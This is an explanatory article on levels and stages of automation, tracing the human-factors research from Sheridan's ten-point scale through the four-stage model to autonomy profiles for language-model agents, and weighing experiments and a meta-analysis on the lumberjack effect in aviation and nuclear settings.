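# Stage-by-stage automation levels and autonomy profiles for language-model agents

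## What are stages and levels of automation?

Levels of automation are steps on an ordered scale that runs from a person doing a task unaided to a machine doing it alone. The steps in between differ in how much of the work the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and engineers have applied it to aircraft cockpits, air traffic control, cars and medical devices. Stages of automation, a later refinement, split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and give each function its own level.

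*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the four-stage version. It defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully does something a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. Because this definition depends on human work, what counts as automation changes over time. Once a machine has taken over a function completely and permanently, the function looks like ordinary machine operation. Automatic lifts, for example, replaced attendants, but hardly anyone now thinks of a lift as automation. The definition also includes partial automation, which makes automation a matter of degree that needs a scale to describe it.

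### The ten-point scale

The best-known scale goes back to undersea research in the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed what engineers then knew about operating underwater vehicles remotely. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and often arms that a person controls from a distance. They focused largely on supervisory control, in which a person gives orders and watches while a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods. Their scale named the levels between manual and autonomous control, where such systems fall. The table paraphrases a revised version of the scale from the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote.

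| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | All decisions and actions |
| 2 | Lays out the full range of options | The choice and the action |
| 3 | Cuts the range to a few | The choice and the action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Freedom to take it or do something else |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out on approval | A yes before anything happens |
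| 6 | Announces one option and carries it out after a delay | A limited time to stop it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowledge after the fact |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | The right to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports when it judges a report useful | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Suppose an undersea vehicle is heading for a rock and needs a new course. At level 3, the computer shows the operator on the ship a few possible courses, and she picks one and steers it. At level 5, it shows her a single course and steers it once she presses a key. At level 6, it shows the same course with a countdown and steers it when the time runs out unless she stops it. Levels 5 and 6 often lead to the same manoeuvre, but if the operator is distracted or away from her desk, the vehicle stays on its old course at level 5 and turns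 at level 6. At level 7, the vehicle turns and she reads about it afterwards.

Before deciding what to do about the rock, a person or machine has to pick up an echo on the sonar, tell the rock from a shoal of fish, and work out that the vehicle will reach it in two minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues found the scale incomplete because it deals mainly with decisions and actions, whereas a machine can also take over gathering and interpreting the information they depend on.

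Because of this omission, the ten-point scale can give the same number to two vehicles that show their operators different information. Both might operate at level 4, where the computer recommends one course and the operator may refuse it. On the first vehicle, the operator sees the raw sonar picture beside the recommendation and may spot a rock that the computer missed. On the second, the computer displays only the objects it has classified as obstacles, so the operator has much less on which to base a refusal.

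### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues started from a simple account of how people process information. A person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, reaches a decision, and responds. A machine can perform a counterpart of each step, and these counterparts are the four stages, which the 2000 paper also calls types.

Driving with a navigation app is an everyday example of the stages, and the insulin systems that some people with type 1 diabetes wear are a medical one. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes three components: a sensor that measures glucose continuously, a pump, and an algorithm that adjusts the pump in response to the sensor.

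| Stage | What it covers | Car journey | Insulin system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and registering data | The app collects the car's position and traffic reports | The sensor measures glucose |
| Information analysis | Combining data, drawing inferences, predicting | The app estimates the arrival time on each route | The algorithm predicts glucose, usually 30 to 60 minutes ahead |
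| Decision selection | Choosing among alternatives | The app picks a route | The algorithm sets the dose |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The driver steers | The pump delivers the insulin, often in small doses every five minutes |

In an ordinary car, the driver still does the last stage, action implementation, by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues give the photocopier as an everyday example of a machine that automates this stage. A user can sort the pages herself or let the machine sort, collate and staple them.

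At the information stages, levels depend largely on how much the machine does to the data before a person sees them. The ten-point scale does not apply word for word here, because a sensor has no course of action to propose for approval. In the 2000 paper, a radar that scans the sky in a fixed pattern has a low level of acquisition automation. Highlighting is a moderate level, because the raw data stay visible. Filtering is a higher level, because the operator sees only what the machine has selected.

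*Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automated judging, includes a table of automation levels for the stages of a legal decision. At the low level of information acquisition, the computer gathers and displays information and offers filters. At the intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at the high level it filters and ranks what it displays. At full automation it still gathers, filters and ranks information, but displays none of it. At the low level of analysis, the computer makes a prediction that a human must interpret. At the next level, the computer also interprets the prediction, and the human follows along in case something goes wrong.

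Because each stage has its own scale, a single system can have different levels of automation at different stages. The 2000 paper illustrates this with two hypothetical systems. System A has moderate to high automation of information acquisition and low automation of the other three stages, while System B has high automation at all four. A hospital monitor that collects a patient's vital signs and leaves the rest to the nurse would resemble A, and an insulin system running overnight comes close to B.

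At mealtimes, nearly all current insulin systems require the user to enter the carbohydrate content by hand, as Galeano and colleagues report. The exception is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which needs only a rough description of the meal. The algorithm receives glucose readings automatically but depends on the user for information about food. A level for "information acquisition" therefore means little unless we know which information and which use of the device it refers to.

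Classifying AI tools by stage can show that they automate much less of a task than their label suggests. Medication reconciliation, for example, involves compiling an accurate list of a patient's medicines, comparing it with other lists such as the current orders, and resolving the discrepancies. In *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026) matched these three tasks to information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection, and then classified 94 studies of AI tools by stage. Ninety-two of the studies automated information acquisition alone, typically by extracting medicines from clinical notes or identifying pills in photographs. Two also flagged discrepancies between lists, and none automated the decision about what to do with a discrepancy. The search ended in June 2024 and nearly all the studies developed models on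 past data, so the counts describe what researchers had worked on, not what hospitals use now.

An autonomy profile is a list of levels, like those of systems A and B, that describes one system in one use. It has one entry for each stage, or for each dimension in some other set. A single level is one number or rank for the autonomy of the whole system. Some systems let the machine or the user change the entries in a profile during operation. Designers have reason to consider the entries separately because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can create new coordination work. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether it matters which stage the machine takes over.

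Parasuraman and colleagues offered the four stages as a practical aid to design, not as a theory of the mind. They called the four-stage account almost certainly a gross simplification, and they pointed out that in most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time. A driver keeps watching the road while she turns the wheel, and what she sees changes how far she turns it. The insulin system also runs in a cycle, since each dose affects later glucose readings. They defended the rough division into four because it helps designers decide which functions to automate and how far. This reasoning is fair for the cockpits and control rooms they had in mind, where engineers build the sensor, the display and the actuator as separate parts, but it should be re-examined for systems in which one component does all four jobs.

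### Language-model agents

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that generates text in reply to text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a simple one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A loop turns the model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, often called a harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and passes it to the model. The model either writes a final answer for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries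 the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a final answer. During one request, the same model may therefore look for information, interpret it, choose a next step and trigger the action.

People who classify these agents have mostly assigned each one a single level of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, and an observer can only monitor it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the history of such levels from Sheridan and Verplank through the four-stage model to the car industry's levels of driving automation, and then adopts the five user roles as its measure of autonomy.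 A single level suits a risk scheme because it ranks agents, so an organisation can attach stricter controls to each higher level.

Other single scales rank different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, identifies scales that grade the user's role, the agent's role towards the user, or the agent's task performance. An agent may rank differently on each.

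Evidence from use suggests that a single automation level can hide how people and agents divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The sessions come from one product, a model did the classifying, and planning and execution are not the four stages. Still, an agent that makes about 30% of planning decisions and 80% of execution decisions has no obvious single level, and an average would not reflect its share of either.

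Each stage can be rated on a scale from 0 to 4. At 0, the human does the work; at 1, the agent helps on request; at 2, the agent does the work after approval; at 3, it does the work and reports it; and at 4, it does the work without reporting it. Suppose a coding agent reads files without mentioning them (4), reports what it thinks the fault is (3), and waits for the user to approve both its plan (2) and each command (2). Its profile is 4, 3, 2, 2. If the user stops approving individual commands but still approves the plan, and the agent reports what it has run, the profile becomes 4, 3, 2, 3. A single level for the whole agent would either stay the same, and so would not show the change, or rise without showing whether the user had also stopped approving the plan.

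The same worry has come up in medicine, where *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy on four linked dimensions so that one label does not hide important differences. The dimensions cover what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow can run without input, and which powers and responsibilities people keep, so they differ from the four stages. Anyone who gives up the single level for a language-model agent therefore has to choose a replacement. Of the candidates, the four stages have the longest research record, but that research was on machines built quite differently. Readers would also have to take in four entries instead of one. Does one level per stage describe such an agent better than one level for the whole, and can the description stay short enough that people will read it?

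## How is a level chosen for each stage?

Parasuraman and colleagues presented their four-stage model with a procedure for choosing levels. The designer proposes a level for one stage and asks how well people would perform with that much automation. She then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be, adjusts the level, and repeats the checks. When the level passes, she moves on to the next stage, until she has covered all four.

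### Testing a proposed level

An air traffic control tool that works out how to separate two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other automates decision selection. Parasuraman and colleagues give a hypothetical result for such a stage, in which level 4, where the computer recommends one option, improves on manual work, but any level above 6 makes performance worse. The designer would then choose a level from 4 to 6 based on reliability and the consequences of errors.

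The first check, on human performance, covers four effects, one of which is mental workload. A tool can lower it by doing calculations that controllers used to do in their heads, or raise it by requiring a lot of typing. Reducing workload can also be a problem. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its 2003 *Human Factors Design Standard* that poorly designed automation can add work when people are already busy, as pilots are at take-off, and remove it when they have little to do, as on a long cruise.

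Automation also affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. This awareness tends to suffer when a machine makes the decisions, because people are less likely to notice changes that another person or a machine controls. Complacency means checking too little on a machine that is nearly always right, and so missing its rare errors. The last effect is loss of skill, which happens slowly as people stop practising work the machine now does.

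Much of the harm appears only when the machine fails and a person has to take over. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council panel predicted that controllers with weaker skills and less awareness of the traffic would have a longer recovery response time, which is the time a controller needs to respond properly to an unexpected failure. Safety depends on the margin between the time available and the time needed. Suppose the tool fails 90 seconds before two aircraft come too close. A controller who needs 40 seconds has 50 to spare, but one who needs 80 has only 10. Automation may also let more aircraft into the same airspace, and the panel expected denser traffic to reduce awareness further.

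Reliability comes next, and it is hard to capture in a single figure. The National Research Council panel urged extreme caution with estimates such as .997 for a whole system. Such a number is an average with wide uncertainty, and it leaves out failures that no analyst foresaw, such as the panel's example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger. It is also extremely difficult to estimate the reliability of software and of people, and an air traffic control system depends on both.

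The reliability a tool needs depends on the level proposed for it. In *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) drafted a rule that decision aids should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. They cite research in which alerts that were 70 to 75% accurate were more useful than no alerts, particularly when people were busy. At level 4, a controller can reject the three suggestions in ten that may be wrong, but at level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, the same tool could send three wrong instructions in every ten.

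The consequences of an error vary from task to task, even at one workstation. For example, an air traffic controller hands off an aircraft to a colleague when it leaves the controller's area. The National Research Council panel considered an automated decision to do this predictable and fairly low in risk. The outcome of a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to an aircraft, is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The panel accepted high levels of decision automation for tasks like the handoff but not for tasks like the clearance. The level should therefore be chosen for each function according to its risks, and one workstation may need several levels.

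### Warning the pilot or taking control

Two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground show how much can depend on the level of one stage. Parasuraman and colleagues put the ground-proximity warning system at level 4 of decision selection, because it recommends a single manoeuvre and the pilot may ignore it. They put automatic ground-collision avoidance, then a proposal for combat aircraft, at level 7, because it takes control if the pilot does not. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014 and has saved 13 pilots.

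*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's own magazine, explains that the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb, and then returns control. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. He could not respond to his instructor, who was shouting at him over the radio to recover, and could not have responded to a level 4 warning.

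Level 7 can suit a decision on which a life depends. Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels of decision automation when a person would not have time to respond. The other checks also support level 7 here. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes of this type and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure in tests over 103 flights. To limit the effects of a needless intervention, the system's requirements rank doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

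The system in service prompts the pilot before it acts, and Lockheed Martin notes that the pilot can override it. Both features resemble level 6, at which a person has a limited time to stop the machine, so the system does not fit level 7 exactly.

### The air traffic control profile

The procedure sets a ceiling for each stage, the highest level that a designer may use there. With a ceiling of 4 for decision selection, the designer may build a tool that recommends one solution, or choose a lower level, where the tool lists every solution or gives no help. A profile made of ceilings therefore describes what a system may do, but not which levels it is using at a given moment.

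Parasuraman and colleagues worked out such a profile for future air traffic control systems.

| Stage | Ceiling | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | The system proves reliable |
| Information analysis | High | The system proves reliable |
| Decision selection | High | The situation carries little risk |
| Decision selection | Level 4, recommending one option | The situation is risky |
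| Action implementation | Moderate, with some action left to the controller | Designers have automated risky decisions beyond level 4 anyway |

Their example of a risky situation is an aircraft that has to climb through another's altitude in crowded airspace. A tool may propose safe ways to do this, but it should not select one without the controller. The last row is a fallback for designers who exceed the maximum level in the row above.

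The profile grew out of the 1998 report, in which a National Research Council panel recommended the same limit on risky decisions. The panel allowed exceptions if designers guarded against loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and made sure that people could recover from a failure. In 2003 the FAA turned the limit into a design rule that automation should at most suggest a preferred alternative for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The rule was still in the 2016 edition of the standard, but the revision that Cardosi and colleagues drafted has no direct counterpart. It has a more general rule that decision aids should assist human decision makers and not replace them.

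The high ceilings for the two information stages depend on reliability, which matters more when a tool removes data than when it only highlights some. Suppose the tool picks out two aircraft that may come too close and misses a third climbing towards them. If it highlights the pair and greys out the rest, an option the National Research Council panel describes, the controller may still spot the third aircraft. If it removes everything it classifies as irrelevant, she cannot correct the mistake from her display.

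Highlighting can still mislead, since a controller looking at the wrong pair of aircraft may not look at the grey pair. The FAA standard warns that invalid cues can be harmful and advises designers to make other sources of information as prominent as the automated ones. Cardosi and colleagues' draft proposes an option between highlighting and removal, in which the data behind a decision aid should be visible or accessible for checking, but designers may hide noncritical data until the user asks for them.

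### Why the last two levels depend on each other

A designer cannot choose the level of action implementation without knowing the level of decision selection, because carrying out a machine's decision gives a person a last chance to notice that it is wrong. For this reason, Parasuraman and colleagues would leave some action to the controller when risky decisions are highly automated. The National Research Council panel gave similar advice for level 4. A controller who accepts a recommended clearance can read it to the pilot over the radio or send it as a digital message with a single key. The panel preferred reading it aloud because this would encourage the controller to review the recommendation.

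The National Research Council panel applied the same idea to the cockpit. Digital messages from the ground can contain instructions that affect control of the aircraft, and software could load them straight into the flight management system, the computer that guides the flight. The panel recommended requiring the pilot to actively choose to load them.

A pilot who must make an active choice can still miss the error. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied systems that propose an action and need the operator's agreement. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. In each descent, either the clearance had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts and so did not intervene, especially under time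 pressure or when the fault lay in the implementation. Agreeing to an action takes less effort than performing it, so the study is not a direct test of manual execution. But it suggests that a human step is worth little unless the operator has the time and information to judge the proposal, and the information depends on the levels chosen for the first two stages.

The ten-point scale makes this dependence harder to see because, from level 5 upwards, its descriptions include carrying out the action. A designer who chooses level 7 for decision selection has also decided that the machine will act. The National Research Council panel recognised this and applied its separate choice between manual and automatic action only to the lower decision levels. The fallback in the 2000 profile therefore requires a form of high decision automation that the scale does not describe, in which the computer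 alone chooses the clearance but the controller still has to issue it.

The FAA standard also advises against automating only part of a behavioural module, which is a set of actions a person has practised so often that they perform it as a unit with little effort. Automating only part of a module brings no advantage and may make performance worse. If a controller's module spans two stages, the designer has a reason to give both stages the same level, even if checking each stage separately would have led to different levels.

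### What the procedure leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues gave ten levels for decision selection but did not fix the number for the other three stages, so designers may choose incompatible scales. The National Research Council panel allowed only two levels of action, manual and automated, whereas the 2000 profile has a moderate one. The panel combined information acquisition with analysis and rated a system by how many of six features it has. These include filtering, estimates of how far to trust the data, and checks that compare one sensor with another, so a system can reach a higher level by hiding data from the controller or by helping her to doubt it. Two systems with "high" information automation may therefore differ considerably in how much data she sees and how much help she gets in judging its reliability.

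The 2000 paper also has no formula for weighing the criteria against one another. For example, controllers might be able to cope with the expected traffic only if the separation tool works at level 6, but lose too much skill at anything above level 4. The designer can improve the tool, add training or limit the traffic, and then repeat the checks. If none of that works, she has to judge which harm is worse, and another designer with the same evidence might set a different maximum level.

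The National Research Council panel called for models that might reduce the guesswork in choosing a level. These models would estimate how people's loss of awareness and skill affects safety as automation increases, and compare that effect with the gains from lower workload and better information. Building them requires measurements of how people perform at different levels and stages of automation, especially when the automation fails.

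## Does it matter which stage is automated?

A profile with a separate entry for each stage is more useful than one number for the total amount of automation only if the effect on people depends on which stage is automated. The clearest comparisons so far are between machines that show people what is happening and machines that also recommend what to do about it.

### Describing a situation or recommending an action

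Ice changes how an aircraft handles, and a pilot who encounters it while approaching an airport has little time to decide how to respond. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays that might help. A status display shows the aircraft's condition, such as where ice has built up, which automates information analysis. A command display recommends a response, which automates part of decision selection.

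Of the 27 pilots, nine had no aid, nine had the status display and nine had the command display. Each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Across these approaches, the researchers varied the aid's accuracy, the pilot's familiarity with the icing condition, when the icing began and the use of the autopilot.

When the aid was accurate, pilots handled the icing better with either display than without one. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots who had no aid. Wrong information hurt performance especially with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

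A likely explanation is that a pilot with a wrong status display still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the diagnosis does not fit how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot given a wrong command can follow it without thinking through the diagnosis. However, the experiment measured how well pilots flew, not how they reasoned, and it had only nine pilots in each group.

The result also casts doubt on Cardosi and colleagues' 70% reliability threshold for recommendations, because the research behind it was about alerts. An alert signals that something is wrong, so it is more like a status display than a command. Recommendations may need a higher threshold than alerts.

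### Ranking the results of 18 experiments

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader pattern in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when the machine fails. Both higher levels and later stages of automation count as a higher degree. The pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The paper's main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study combining the results of earlier ones, by three of the same researchers and another colleague.

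The 2014 team searched for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them separately by how well people performed, by workload and by situation awareness. Two conditions shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

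Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is based on comparing every pair of conditions to see whether the one with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome. Tau is +1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if the reverse is true of every pair, and 0 if the two cases are equally common.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ significantly. The automation and performance rankings agree on two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied in performance. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The usual correction for ties changes the divisor to √(3 × 2), because the automation ranking separates three pairs and the performance ranking separates only two. Tau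 is then 2/√6, or about .82. Two of the 18 experiments have exactly this value for routine performance.

Tau measures only the order of the results, not their size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1, whether people were a second slower or a minute slower.

The team then averaged the taus, weighting each experiment equally regardless of how many people took part. In the table, "return to manual" means that a person takes over a task after the automation doing it fails.

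| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +.51 | Below .001 |
| Performance on return to manual | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | About .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. For workload, the meta-analysis reports a p-value of .056, but its test statistic, a t of −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about .11.

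The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Twelve of the 16 experiments found it, three found no effect and one found the opposite. More automation went with worse performance on return to manual control in five of nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them, to about .06 for return to manual control and .10 for situation awareness.

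The workload result is weaker still. Six experiments found that more automation reduced workload, two found that it increased workload, and four found no effect. The team also measured how well people did a second task at the same time, since having less to do on the main task leaves more attention to spare. While the automation worked, the average tau was +.29, but five of the eight experiments found no effect.

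These averages do not separate the effect of more automation from the effect of having any automation at all. The team ranked fully manual work below every automated condition, so tau for routine performance would be positive even in an experiment where all the aids helped equally.

### The boundary between analysis and decision

The 2014 team suspected that the harm was greatest where automation moved from information analysis to decision selection. Six of the 18 experiments, including Sarter and Schroeder's, tested conditions on both sides of this boundary. There, the average tau for routine performance rose to +.68, and the average for return to manual fell to −.90. If these figures are sound, they strongly support profiles, because a designer who adds automation should worry more about crossing this boundary than about other increases.

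The −.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure return to manual. The two had taus of −1 and −.82. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published both, in 2011 and 2012, and all the participants were students. All six experiments contributed to the figure for routine performance, but the individual values in the meta-analysis average .74, not the .68 it reports.

The other seven experiments that measured return to manual have an average tau of only −.17, with values from −.84 to +.33. These results do not rule out a drop in performance, but the overall evidence for one is much weaker without the two boundary experiments.

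How the team found the boundary is another reason for caution. They looked for a feature shared by the experiments with the strongest trade-offs, then calculated the average for experiments with that feature. Such a search tends to find a shared feature even if there is no real pattern. The distinction between understanding a situation and acting on it is old in human factors, so the team did not invent it to fit the data, but they need new experiments to confirm that it matters here.

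Their explanation draws on the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it. On this account, a person who chooses her own actions stays aware of the situation and is better prepared to take over. The results on situation awareness give this little support. Three of the six boundary experiments measured awareness, and it fell in only one. Their average tau is −.24, slightly weaker than the −.29 for all the experiments. In one of the two experiments behind the −.90, people did worse when they returned to manual control, with no measured loss of awareness.

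It is also unclear whether the stage or the amount of automation causes the harm. An aid that recommends an action has usually interpreted the data first, so an experiment that compares aids with and without recommendations is often also comparing three automated stages with two. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test a machine that recommends an action but leaves the analysis to a person.

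*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a weapons experiment in which participants responded more slowly on a monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation, even though the automation did not fail. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Participants made more tracking errors when they worked manually than in either automated condition. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to pilots because people perform better that way, apart from any ethical reason. This fits the idea that automating decisions harms performance in a way that automating information does not. But full automation took both the decision and the action away from the pilot, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

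### Students and professionals

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), who study nuclear control rooms, argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this makes the meta-analysis a poor guide to complex work. They accept that the findings may help designers of simple systems, but they object to applying results from tasks that a student can learn in a few hours to work that takes years of training.

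Automation may affect students and licensed operators differently. A student who learns a task while a machine makes the decisions may never learn to make them herself, and will do badly if the machine stops. A licensed operator has already made such decisions many times. But a professional can lose skill over years of relying on automation, which a one-day experiment cannot measure.

Jamieson and Skraaning supported their argument by listing the four experiments whose participants were not students and adding one of their own with nuclear operators. The table gives tau for each outcome, with a dash where there is no result.

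| Participants | Setting | Routine performance | Return to manual | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task | Routing unmanned aircraft | −.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | Scheduling several unmanned aircraft | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity traffic simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
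| Airline pilots (Sarter and Schroeder) | Full flight simulator | +1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | Full control-room simulator | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

These results do not look like the lumberjack effect, because only the pilots did better with more automation and nobody lost situation awareness. But the only result for return to manual control comes from the air traffic controllers. The 2014 team reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there is little evidence of a trade-off in complex work. One result is not enough to support either conclusion about what happens when professionals have to take over.

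The zeros mean only that a difference was not statistically significant. The experiment on routing unmanned aircraft had six participants, and the one on scheduling them had three at each level of automation. With groups this small, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The −.82 for routing is harder to dismiss because of sample size, since it is a significant result in the direction opposite to the prediction.

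#### The nuclear experiment

The fullest test with professionals was in nuclear power, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) describe it in detail in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full control-room simulator. Each crew followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure-relief system, both manually and with each of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

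In every scenario, a relief valve stuck open during the test, and the crew could deal with it by closing a second valve, the block valve. Later, a disturbance occurred in the plant and the reactor shut down automatically, which made the stuck valve a problem again. If the crew was slow to close the block valve, the plant could lose coolant.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The effect was large. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores after the researchers adjusted for differences between crews.

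Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect properly. Their most important objection is that a valve failed in the experiment, whereas the effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice, for example when the procedure system suggests a wrong step. A procedure system that works as intended might well help a crew manage a broken valve, and more automation might help more.

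This objection is mostly right, but the valve did affect the automation. Because it stayed open, the conditions for the procedure's next step were not met, and the procedure system could not continue. The crews therefore had to solve a problem that the automation could not. They did not have to notice that the automation was misleading them, and they did not lose its help without warning.

Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is also strong. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. General knowledge of the plant would also raise the score. Pausing a scenario to question operators would have measured their awareness more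 directly but interrupted realistic work. The rise in measured awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the crews better informed about the plant's current state.

The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which agrees with the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings are worth taking seriously because experienced operators may sense that a system would leave them unprepared for a harder problem. But they may also have disliked a system that was new to them, and their performance did not get worse.

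With only eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a power of .94). The small sample is therefore a less convincing explanation for the lack of a significant effect.

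The remaining objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare normal work with work during a failure. However, Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table listed the performance result of what appears to be the same experiment as routine performance, while in 2020 they treated it as performance during a failure. Both descriptions are defensible because the procedure system was working normally while the plant was not. The comparison with the meta-analysis therefore depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a failure.

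Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether its findings apply there. They add that aviation accident reports often list loss of awareness as a possible cause. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not that it becomes more common with a higher degree of automation, because they leave out the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

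### Different kinds of failure

Much of this dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish between wrong advice, a loss of automation, and a fault in the equipment that the automation controls. A person who receives wrong advice has to recognise that it is wrong. If the automation stops, she usually knows she must act, but she may have lost track of the situation or be out of practice.

The evidence that the stage matters when advice is wrong includes a study of professionals. In a realistic simulator, Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse at a task from their own job when given a wrong command than when given a wrong description. The meta-analysis's averages and Jamieson and Skraaning's table both omit this result because they include only the pilots' routine performance, so the table understates the evidence of harm to professionals' performance. The finding comes from a single experiment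 on one kind of emergency and needs repeating with larger groups.

Only two experiments, both with students, support a boundary between analysis and decision when automation is suddenly lost. The air traffic controllers showed no significant effect, and the nuclear crews never faced this kind of failure. A designer has reason to be careful about automating decisions that a person may have to take over, but cannot use the −.90 figure to predict how badly a trained operator would perform.

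The nuclear experiment is the best evidence here for cases where the equipment fails but the automation still works as designed, and it gives no reason to prefer less automation in those cases. A hospital or a control room may face all of these failures, and the level of automation that is safest for one kind of failure may not be safest for the others.

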